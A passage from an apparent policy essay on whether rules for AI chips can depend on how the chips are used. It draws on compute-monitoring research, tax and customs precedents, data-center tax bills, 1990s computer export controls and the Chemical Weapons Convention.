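The experiments used much smaller systems than an authority would monitor. Both studies with current probes used one H200, and the model trained in Kimpson's had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight chips, while the largest clusters have more than 100,000. A large cluster may be easier to classify because its chips have to exchange data in a regular pattern, but it also runs many jobs at once, has cooling equipment and power supplies that blur the signal, and contains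 chips that fail. Measurements in a working data center, with the operator trying to hide some of the training, would be more informative than further tests on one chip.

Mixed workloads make declared use hard to check even when everyone is honest. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a facility may have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones. Their detector would pick up those runs too, and it would be hard to tell which run a signal came from or how large that run was. This matters for the MIRI draft treaty, whose rules depend on the size of each run. Some inference, such as bulk evaluation of a model, may also look like training. Reinforcement learning can look like inference, since much of the training run consists of it.

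Every method needs some cooperation from the operator, at least to give inspectors physical access. A current probe probably also requires continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson's method also requires a trustworthy recording of the declared work, made on the operator's own hardware. If the recording leaves out a permitted workload, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

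Protected chip readings would require less on-site presence, but someone would have to build the protection first. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware-based controls, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. An authority that wanted results sooner would have to rely on external meters or operators' reports. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures for training, with no independent technical way to verify them.

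Checking use also exposes information unrelated to compliance. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings protect privacy because they contain no model parameters, training data or program code. This is an advantage over inspecting files, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of models, and reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model processed it. An inspector with a fast probe on a hospital's server might therefore learn more than whether the hospital was training a model.

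The authority could reduce this risk by using slower meters, processing the signal on site and passing on only the result. But a slower meter may need hours where a probe needs seconds, and an owner who receives only a result has less evidence to contest a false alarm. Customer checks raise a separate privacy problem, because operators have to collect information about their customers' owners and purposes even when the work is harmless.

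Even a perfect measurement would identify only the type of workload. Two clusters that train the same model, one for a German hospital and one for a Chinese bank, would draw power in the same way, although only the bank's training could require a license under the November 2026 rule. To learn who the customer is and what the results are for, the authority has to examine contracts, payments and the declarations it was trying to check.

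## What tax and customs law shows

Tax authorities have for decades charged different amounts on identical goods based on their use. They have judged the same kinds of declarations that a use-based rule for chips would rely on, and courts have decided what "designed for" and "used for" mean in disputes over large sums.

### Red dye in diesel fuel

The US government taxes diesel at 24.4 cents a gallon when trucks burn it on public roads, but not when farmers use it in tractors or families heat their homes with it. Until the early 1990s the exemption depended mainly on paperwork, so a dealer could buy fuel tax-free as heating oil and sell it to truckers.

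Congress changed the rule in 1993. Under section 4082 of the Internal Revenue Code, diesel can leave the terminal (the depot where tanker trucks load) untaxed only if it is meant for an exempt use and the supplier has dyed it red. An inspector can then sample the fuel in a truck's tank at the roadside. Red fuel in a highway truck is generally a violation, regardless of the driver's stated destination.

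The economists Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger estimated in 2008 that sales of taxed diesel rose about 26 percent after dyeing began, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Much of the fuel sold as heating oil had evidently been going into trucks.

The penalty for misusing dyed fuel is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is more. A trucker who fills a 100-gallon tank with it saves $24.40 in federal tax and risks a $1,000 penalty. By the formula applied earlier to false customs declarations, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 2.4 percent. Where a declaration leaves no trace in the goods, customs would need far higher penalties or far more inspections to deter cheating as effectively.

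Some tax evaders switched to kerosene, which diesel engines can also burn, and Congress put it under similar dye rules in 1998. In Britain and Ireland, criminals strip the dye out with chemicals, so in 2015 the two governments added a marker that is harder to remove.

A chipmaker could copy part of this system by permanently marking each exempt chip with a label, such as "inference only", that an inspector could read electronically. But the dye works because the taxed use happens in a recognizable place. A highway truck rarely has a lawful reason to carry red fuel, so an inspector who finds it there doesn't need to see the truck being driven. A data center that trains models looks much like one that serves a chatbot, and many do both, so an inspector couldn't tell from a marked chip's location whether it was being used for training.

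A mark would be more useful where two uses happen in different places. If an inspector found a card marked "home use only" in a data-center rack, or a chip marked "U.S. use only" in Shenzhen, the mark and the location would be enough to establish a violation. To enforce a line between training and inference, the inspector would still have to measure what the chip was doing.

### Computers as "listed property"

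Congress took another approach to computers in 1984, because it feared that people were deducting machines they used mostly at home for pleasure. Section 280F of the tax code made computers "listed property", a category that also included cars. Owners could use the fastest depreciation schedules only if business use exceeded 50 percent. If business use later fell to 50 percent or less, they had to pay back part of the benefit.

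Suppose an accountant used a home computer for clients 30 hours a week and her children played games on it for 25. Business use was about 55 percent, so she qualified. If the children had played for five more hours, business use would have been exactly 50 percent and she would not have qualified.

Only the household could know those hours, so the law required the owner to substantiate them. The 1984 version required "contemporaneous" records, meaning a log kept at the time. After taxpayers protested, Congress dropped that requirement in 1985 and let owners support their claims with other evidence.

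The statute also had an exception for computers that stayed at a regular business establishment and that the business owned or leased. Congress accepted location as a proxy for use, so an office didn't have to log the use of its computers, even if employees sometimes played games on them.

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 took computers off the list for equipment that owners began using after that year. Congress had already removed mobile phones in 2010. Most likely, the logs were no longer worth requiring because nearly every business relied on computers by then, and a typical machine had become so cheap that little tax was at stake. Owners may still deduct only business use, but they no longer have to follow the special rules for proving it.

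An H100 AI chip costs about ten times as much as a good office computer, so each false claim is worth more. Cloud companies also log chip-hours automatically for billing, so record-keeping would burden them less than it burdened the accountant. But the tax authority would still depend on records that the taxpayer controls.

### Goods classified by what they are or how people use them

Customs officers classify most goods by what they are when they arrive. Under the international tariff code, a server is classified as an automatic data-processing machine whether it will be used to train models or store payroll records. For some goods, however, the US tariff schedule makes the duty depend on use, and it distinguishes two kinds of use.

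A product's principal use is the main use Americans make of its class of goods at about the time of import. To identify it, courts look at the product's physical features, how sellers market it, what buyers expect and where it is sold. One importer's plans for a shipment don't decide the matter. Under this test, all H100s would probably count as AI hardware, including those a weather service bought for simulations. A gaming card would count as a gaming product until most of its buyers used it for something else, and then every card of that model could change category.

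Classification by actual use depends on the individual shipment. The importer must intend the qualifying use when the goods arrive, then put them to that use and furnish proof within three years of entry. Farm equipment can enter duty-free under such a provision. This test suits a tractor, which an importer can show working on a farm, better than a chip, which might do exempt work most of the time and other work the rest. The January 2026 chip tariff relies on declarations of actual use.

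### Ford's rear seats

Between 2009 and 2013, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey. The United States charges a 2.5 percent duty on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25 percent on vans for carrying goods. On a $20,000 van, the duty is $500 at the lower rate and $5,000 at the higher rate.

Ford shipped the vans with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, a contractor removed the rear seats and seat belts from those that customers had ordered for cargo, and covered the footwell with a panel.

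In 2017 the Court of International Trade ruled for Ford, holding that customs must classify goods in the condition in which they arrive and that a manufacturer may design a product to qualify for a lower duty. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2019, in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*. It reasoned that the words "principally designed for" make intended use relevant, so a court could consider what Ford did with the seats after import. Ford therefore owed a 25 percent duty on the vans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020, and in March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims that it had misclassified and undervalued the vans. The settlement did not establish that Ford was liable.

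Both sides agreed that the seats were there, but they disputed whether a feature that Ford meant to remove within days should count. Importers could try the same maneuver under a design-purpose test for chips. If a rule exempted workstation cards, an importer could bring in cards with display sockets and noisy fans, then replace both in a warehouse and install the cards in servers. The Ford ruling suggests that a court might disregard those temporary features if the law refers to design.

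An importer would find it harder to avoid a limit on total processing performance by removing parts, because taking off a fan doesn't change how fast a chip multiplies numbers. The duty would be the same with or without the fan, so the customs broker would have no reason to ask what happened to the card in the warehouse.

The government eventually won, but the settlement came eleven years after the last disputed shipments. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak expects a cutting-edge data center to replace its servers within three years. If a dispute over chips lasted as long as Ford's, the government could still recover the duty, but it would be too late to stop anyone from using the chips.

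### Levies on copying equipment

A similar problem arose in copyright law with devices that can copy music. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 requires makers and importers of digital audio recording devices to pay a 2 percent royalty, which goes to musicians and record companies. It covers a device only if the recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose" of making digital audio copies for private use. BIS used similar wording when it limited part of its chip controls to products "designed or marketed" for data centers.

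The test left out personal computers, since nobody designed them mainly to copy music. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that stored about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record industry sued, arguing that the Rio was a recording device and that Diamond had to pay the royalty and build in copying controls.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in 1999. The act covered only devices that could copy from a digital music recording or a transmission of one. The Rio copied only from a hard drive, which also holds programs and other data and so isn't a music recording under the act. The industry objected that anyone could then escape the act by passing music through a computer. The court accepted that this was a loophole but concluded that Congress had written it into the law.

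People went on to copy music with computers, and the royalty did not cover most of that copying. A primary-purpose test fails when general-purpose machines replace the specialized products it was written for. The same could happen to a rule on chips designed for data centers if gaming cards became good enough to replace those chips. BIS guards against this by covering any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose. The 1992 act had no equivalent provision.

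Spain made the opposite mistake by charging a levy on blank discs and music players, regardless of who bought them, to compensate authors for private copying. Padawan, a shop that sold such media, refused to pay the roughly €16,800 that a collecting society demanded. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the levy had to be linked to the harm that private copying causes. Spain could not charge it on all such equipment, including equipment that buyers clearly acquired for professional purposes.

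The court allowed a presumption that a private person who obtains equipment uses all of its functions, including copying, so no proof of actual copying was required. The presumption therefore depended on who bought the equipment.

Starting in 2012, Spain replaced the levy with payments from the state budget, but the EU court found in 2016 that this system didn't ensure that private copiers bore the cost. Spain brought back a levy in 2017, with exemptions and refunds for professional buyers. The court had ruled in a 2013 case involving Amazon that countries may charge the levy first and refund it later if collecting it otherwise is impractical and the refund is effective and not too difficult to get.

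*Padawan* interprets an EU copyright directive, so it wouldn't directly govern a tax on chips, but its reasoning would still matter politically. A government that justifies a levy on H100s as compensation for jobs lost to AI will find it hard to explain why a weather service should pay. The government could charge every buyer and offer refunds, so that only buyers who wanted their money back, such as the weather service, would have to prove how they use the chips.

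### Taxing the electricity

Some recent proposals to tax computing would tax the power that chips consume, which avoids having to classify the chips. In its budget for fiscal year 2024, the Biden administration proposed a 30 percent tax on the electricity used to mine cryptocurrency, but Congress didn't enact it.

The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argued that nobody could enforce a tax on the electricity used for cryptocurrency mining. Large mining farms are easy to identify because they often use chips that can do nothing else. But a person can also mine overnight on a gaming PC, and the power company can see only that the home used more electricity. Home energy monitors could show that the computer was working hard, but not whether it was mining, editing video or generating images. Leahey expected a tax on AI's electricity to have the same problem. He recommended taxing the electricity of data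 centers in general, because what the electricity is used for shouldn't matter to a government worried about the climate.

His objection has weakened for large sites, where an inspector could fit current probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's, but it remains strong for millions of home computers, where inspection would cost more than the tax could raise.

Virginia adopted roughly the tax Leahey wanted. In June 2026 its legislature imposed a surtax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers consume, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*. The surtax is temporary and can raise at most $600 million a year for two years. Data centers reach that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. The surtax also applies to electricity that a data center generates itself, so an operator can't avoid it by installing gas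 turbines.

In the same compromise, Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data-center equipment until 2035. TaxProf Blog estimates that the exemption costs about three times as much as the surtax can raise. An H100 running at its full 700 watts all year uses 6,132 kilowatt-hours, for a surtax of about $67. At a 6 percent rate, the exempted sales tax on a $31,000 chip would be $1,860, or nearly 28 years of surtax.

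In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a similar federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would put a fifth of the proceeds into an existing federal trust fund. A hospital group whose data center draws an average of 2 megawatts would pay about $175,000 a year, whether or not it ran any AI.

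Governments can calculate an electricity tax from meters that utilities usually already own. But power is a poor measure of computing. The B200 has more than twice the H100's TPP without needing twice the power, so owners of newer chips pay less tax for the same computation. That is sensible for protecting the grid but a drawback if the purpose is to tax AI.

### What counts as a data center

Even an electricity tax needs a definition of the buildings it covers, and older sales tax law shows that a definition based on use can go out of date. Most states exempt machinery that manufacturers use in production. Walczak explains that the drafters had tangible goods in mind, so the wording did not fit servers that produce digital services. Starting in the late 2000s, states addressed this with separate exemptions for data-center equipment, usually requiring the company to invest a certain amount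 or create jobs. Walczak counts 46 states that exempt manufacturing machinery by right or have no general sales tax, but only two that exempt all data-center equipment by right. He opposes taxing the equipment, and not everyone shares his view that these exemptions are ordinary tax treatment. His history still shows that a use-based category missed a new industry for years.

Wyoming's legislators are trying to define data centers by size. Their bill would assess data centers for property tax at the industrial rate of 11.5 percent instead of the commercial rate of 9.5 percent, raising the tax by about a fifth. In September a committee delayed the bill to find a definition that spared small facilities, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers consider higher taxes for data centers* (2026). On November 30 the committee added a minimum of one acre and advanced the bill by 13 votes to 1.

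One member, J.R. Riggins, immediately asked whether a company could put several buildings on a five-acre site and keep each below an acre. The amendment's sponsor, Cale Case, replied that nobody spending that much would bother to do so over a difference of 2 percentage points, as Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026) reports. He may be right about a difference that small, but Ford went to a lot of trouble over one of 22.5 points.

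Floor area is also a weak measure of computing. A rack of four eight-chip H100 servers holds 32 chips. If each rack takes up 30 square feet, including aisles, 500 racks holding 16,000 chips fit in about a third of an acre, not counting cooling and power equipment. An older data center with slower computers could fill an acre and do far less computing.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would deny "AI data centers" bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once. It defines an AI data center partly by use, as a facility that has at least one graphics processing unit and at least 20 percent of which is "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence".

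The bill doesn't specify what the 20 percent measures. Suppose a data center has 900 ordinary servers that draw half a kilowatt each and 100 H100 servers that run AI, with chips drawing 5.6 kilowatts per server. AI then accounts for 10 percent of the servers but about 55 percent of the power, so the company could claim the deduction if the 20 percent refers to power but not if it refers to servers. The bill also requires a graphics processor, which it defines as a circuit designed to accelerate image rendering, graphics and parallel computing. Google didn't design its TPUs to render images, so a data center full of TPUs might not qualify until the company installed a gaming graphics card.

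The definition also excludes any building with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. A certified facility that only trains language models is therefore not an "AI data center" under this definition. The second half of the bill, which covers disclosure of water and electricity use, avoids these difficulties. It applies to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI, and lets officials request information from the utility.

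### Senator Wyden's proposal

The most developed federal plan comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's Democratic staff published it in an August 2026 white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. The plan would remove several tax benefits from new data centers and charge their operators a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts.

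The starting definition of a data center covers any facility, including part of a larger building, that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. It doesn't mention AI. The staff then exclude internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers (the largest cloud and technology companies), and small corporate IT departments. An IT department qualifies for this exclusion only if the company owns it directly to serve its own workforce and doesn't sell AI, cloud computing or comparable services.

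These exclusions depend partly on use, but at the level of a whole business. A tax inspector can learn from a company's accounts whether it sells cloud services, but not what a particular server computed on a given day. The drawback is that a small operator loses the exclusion if it rents a few racks to a single hyperscaler.

Equipment that companies began using before 2024 would also reduce the tax, except for the largest operators. If a data center had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would fall by 20 percent. This relief would shrink as owners replaced old servers. An owner can easily prove an asset's age with an invoice, and doesn't need to prove it again each year.

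Much of the white paper deals with avoidance. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center does not pay itself for using the data center, so it could report no data-center receipts. The staff would therefore calculate minimum receipts by adding part of the cost of buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The tax would apply to the actual or minimum receipts, whichever were higher.

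Suppose the annual share of asset costs is $200 million, other expenses are $100 million and the markup is 10 percent. The minimum receipts are then $330 million, and a 3 percent tax is $9.9 million even if the company records no sales. The rule would cover operators with data-center assets above a limit such as $25 billion, and facilities that sell more than half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centers. It would also apply when a large company controls a data center through guarantees or financing without owning it. The staff would also cover data centers in space that serve American customers.

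Draft legislation followed on October 23, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). It does not set the tax rate but proposes a higher one for data centers that hyperscalers use, as Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) explains. The draft also uses at least one physical threshold. It would restrict a tax advantage of privately held real estate funds that buy data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, according to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*.

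The proposals define their targets in quite different ways:

| Proposal | Tax change | What brings a data center in |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | More than 1 megawatt of capacity |
| Wyoming | Higher property tax | At least one acre |
| McDonald Rivet | No bonus depreciation or opportunity zone benefits | More than 50 megawatts |
| Warner | No bonus depreciation | At least one GPU and 20 percent AI use, without a green certificate |
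| Wyden, August | Tax on gross receipts, fewer tax benefits | Type of equipment, minus exclusions by business and customer |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Wyden's committee to add megawatt thresholds that would exempt other large industrial users. The thresholds would make the boundary clearer but would also encourage projects sized just below them.

Congress may act on some of this. Wyden is due to chair the committee in 2027, and in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin considers the removal of existing tax benefits more likely than the new tax. A classification error would matter more under the new tax. Walczak cites a model data center with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit. A 3 percent tax on receipts would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit.

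### Taxing the hardware or the services

These proposals require a choice about what to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that machines that could do virtually all economically valuable work may erode the two main tax bases, labor income and human consumption. They distinguish two versions of a computing tax that could replace some of the revenue. One taxes the stock of computing hardware, such as chips and data centers. The other taxes the flow of services that the hardware produces, such as the text and images people buy.

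Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, advise governments to separate final services from productive investment. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes their comparison of a tax on computing hardware to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Drug companies, weather services and banks all use computing to make other things, so a tax on chips raises their costs and can be included several times in the price of a finished product, while a tax on the final sale applies once. Korinek and Lockwood do think that taxing the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term.

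A tax on the stock of AI hardware requires the law to define hardware, which it can do by physical characteristics, regardless of use. A tax on the flow of AI services follows use without anyone having to inspect a chip. If a company uses an H100 to simulate weather, it sells no AI service and owes no tax. If it uses the same chip to answer customers' questions the next day, the tax applies from the first invoice.

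The drafters then have to define an AI service, which is difficult. A search engine may put an AI summary above ordinary results, and a phone company may include a chatbot in its monthly fee. Many services are free to users, so there is no price to tax. The drafters also have to distinguish consumers from businesses, because Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales to businesses. Existing sales taxes make that distinction with certificates and registration numbers, so the authorities have experience with this part.

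Representative Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 would tax tokens instead of sales. According to Leddy, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data and links the tax rate to unemployment. Unlike a sales tax, a token tax can reach free services. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, argues that tokens are also a steadier tax base than the number of operations. If a company halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, the text still replaces as much human work as before. A token tax would stay the same, but a tax on operations would fall by half.

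But developers decide how much text one token contains. A company that redesigned its model to use tokens twice as long would need half as many for the same answer and pay half the tax. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count tokens that a model generates during its own training, which can account for most of the computation in reinforcement learning. The more precisely a tax on services targets AI, the more it depends on records and definitions that AI companies control.

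Wyden's tax on receipts falls between the two versions. It applies to a flow of sales, but those sales include services to businesses, and the minimum for the largest companies is based on the cost of their hardware.

### Whether anyone can define taxable compute

Albrecht, an economist, argues that legislators who tried to write a compute tax would fail to define what it covers. They would want to tax a GPU that trains a language model, but they would also have to decide about a GPU that renders a video game, a laptop that runs code and a phone that corrects spelling. Any definition, he writes, will be either so narrow that companies relabel their computing to escape it or so broad that it taxes everything with a processor. Lobbyists would then target each exemption, whether for medicine, climate research or national security.

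The history of these taxes supports part of his argument. Record companies lost the Rio case because the law covered only devices that could copy from music recordings or transmissions, and the Rio copied from a hard drive. The outcome under Warner's bill could depend on a single gaming card, and the bill's exemption for green buildings has no obvious connection to AI. A tax on "AI compute" that relied on owners to declare it would probably work no better.

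A law can deter relabeling without taxing every phone. The Salinas bill starts at 1 megawatt, enough to power about 1,400 H100s before cooling, so it excludes phones, laptops and gaming PCs. Above that threshold, an operator gains nothing by calling its training runs weather simulations, because the meter records the same number of kilowatt-hours. The operator could divide a site into parts that each use less than 1 megawatt, but a law can count connected sites together, as BIS does for rented computing power. Diesel law takes a similar approach. Congress found no chemical difference between road fuel and heating oil, so it required untaxed fuel to be dyed so that inspectors could tell them apart.

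*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many taxes that do not require a definition of AI hardware. Only two of its 34 options tax chips or computer equipment. Others tax electricity, water, property, corporate profits or capital gains, for which tax authorities already have working definitions.

A tax on all large data centers also applies to payroll systems, video streaming and climate research, so it is a tax on large-scale computing, though AI companies pay much of it. A government can accept that if it wants money for the power grid, since a kilowatt-hour strains the grid equally whatever it is used for. But if the government wants to slow the automation of jobs, it would be taxing many activities unrelated to that goal, and to exempt them it would again have to ask how the hardware is used.

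A clear definition doesn't answer Albrecht's economic objections. A tax on inputs could still make drugs and forecasts more expensive, and operators can still move abroad, where American metering doesn't apply. He prefers a broad consumption tax, which applies whether a person or a machine made the product. Such a tax could raise far more money than a tax on chips, but it would give companies no particular reason to use fewer chips.

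## What export and weapons law shows

Lawmakers have for decades relied on tests of purpose and use, even in export and weapons law, where mistakes are harder to undo than in taxation. The closest precedent for AI chips is the US export control of fast computers in the 1990s. For nearly five years, the government set one limit on computer speed for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia and a lower limit for military buyers there.

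### One computer, two speed limits

At the time, US rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance (TPP), MTOPS described what a machine could do in theory, whatever program its owner ran. A PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor rated about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO).

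President Clinton announced the two limits in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put them into force in January 1996. (The bureau was the forerunner of BIS.) The rule sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no license for Western Europe or Japan, and could sell almost nothing to Iran or North Korea. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and only there did the buyer's purpose change the limit:

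| Speed of the computer | Civilian buyer | Military or weapons-related buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 MTOPS | No license, as a rule | No license, as a rule |
| Above 2,000 and up to 7,000 | No license | License |
| Above 7,000 | License | License |

The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available around the world within two years, and it had found many strategic applications at 10,000 and above. The 2,000 MTOPS figure had a weaker basis. Officials couldn't explain to GAO how they had chosen it, and according to the Stanford University study they relied on, computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control.

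Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian. The number of licenses the Commerce Department approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Some officials and companies concluded that the industry didn't have enough information to judge who was civilian, especially in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the military. Resellers made this harder, and one manufacturer's records listed the end use of several computers only as "resale".

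### Sarov and Changsha

Two cases showed how the new system could fail. The United States had refused several requests to export computers for Russian nuclear work. The laboratory at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, then obtained IBM computers without a license. GAO counts 17 machines, while *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) counts 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing center, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

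US officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, where the Chinese military did weapons research. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Sun distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it to the institute in 1997 without a license. The computer was returned to the United States that November. Hong Kong was in the second tier, where the limit was 10,000 MTOPS for every buyer, so a computer too fast to sell to a Chinese military institute without a license could enter Hong Kong without one.

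As reported, the companies in both cases needed licenses because of who the buyers were, not because of how fast the machines were. The government learned of the sales too late to stop them.

### Notice and inspection

In November 1997, Congress gave the government a chance to review some of the judgments that exporters had been making. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license. The lower limit thus triggered government review of both civilian and military sales. BIS now uses a similar notice procedure for the fastest gaming cards.

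The act also required the Commerce Department to inspect every such computer after delivery. This was more realistic than it would be for AI chips, because US companies exported only 220 of these computers to the entire third tier between January 1996 and September 1997, about ten a month. Even so, China reportedly allowed no inspections until June 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives a backlog of more than 700 checks in China, although McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the official who reported it counted computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

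An inspection also showed only where a computer was. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what a computer was doing and that the inspectors had no training in computers. An expert could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but that would be costly and intrusive. As a condition of a license, the government could require an owner to keep usage logs, accept inspections at short notice or allow remote monitoring. Commerce officials admitted that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. The department left the monitoring of use to exporters.

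### Why the government ended the split

The limits for third-tier countries rose five times in six years:

| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In August 2000 the government gave up the split between military and civilian buyers. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the two limits had reflected the fact that computers with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than computers with four. The agencies judged that this difference no longer existed because better components had become available worldwide. The difficulty of telling military buyers from civilian ones may have contributed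 to the decision, but the agencies didn't mention it in the rule.

The government also kept a use-based rule for the most dangerous buyers. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report on export controls, notes that exporting any computer for use in weapons proliferation still required a license. The episode is therefore evidence against setting separate speed limits for two kinds of buyer when ordinary products are about to exceed both. It is weaker evidence against restricting a narrow set of uses regardless of the computer's speed.

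### What the auditors criticized

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled computers one at a time. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. GAO also found that MTOPS was out of date because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between components. A group of experts had found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

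Raising the limits did not solve these problems, and the government justified the increases poorly. Congress had told the president to report on every military use that a higher limit would permit. The report of August 2000 covered 22 uses, although a study commissioned by the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172. For the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the government predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was doing so. Computers at or below the new limit could do 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing.

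These criticisms support different conclusions. The State Department argued that if clusters already gave China and Russia the computing power they wanted, a higher limit for single machines would do little harm. GAO replied that a cluster is harder to run than to build, and cited a Defense Department analysis that clusters didn't match a purpose-built machine. Neither side had the evidence to settle the dispute, because the government had never systematically studied which countries could use fast computers for which weapons.

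In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with a measure based on calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more. The new measure suits scientific simulation but would underrate AI chips, which are fastest with much shorter numbers. TPP corrects this problem, but another change in computing could make TPP misleading too.

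### How far the computer precedent reaches

The limits rose mainly because fast computers used the same kinds of processors as ordinary ones. By August 2000, a single mass-market processor could reach 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, above the 1996 limit for Chinese military buyers. In 2004, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the old civilian limit too. The same pressure exists today because the fastest gaming cards have passed 4,800 TPP. But data-center AI chips are more specialized than the processors of the 1990s and come from fewer makers, so BIS can probably hold a limit for longer.

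Inspectors would now have far more hardware to check. Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million H20s, nearly 6,000 times the number of fast computers that went to all third-tier countries in those 21 months. An agency that struggled to inspect hundreds of computers couldn't inspect a million chips individually, though it could visit the data centers that hold them. Inspectors may also have better tools. Researchers are testing power probes on AI chips, and nobody seems to have used such probes on the computers of the 1990s, when the alternative was to search the machine's files.

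### Chemicals defined by purpose and listed by name

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses both kinds of definition. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules that determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit.

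Sarin is in Schedule 1, for chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which companies use in inks but which can also be used to make mustard gas. A plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year must declare its production, and one that makes more than ten tonnes is subject to routine inspection. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in huge amounts, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

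The drafters needed both a list and a purpose test because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A list alone would miss chemicals invented later, and it would have to either ban chlorine, which cities use to clean drinking water, or allow its use as a weapon. A purpose test alone would give inspectors no way to choose which factories to inspect first, because thousands handle toxic chemicals and all of them can claim a peaceful purpose. The combination helped after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, because the nerve agent was not on any schedule but the purpose test still prohibited using it to poison people. Governments added agents of this kind to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

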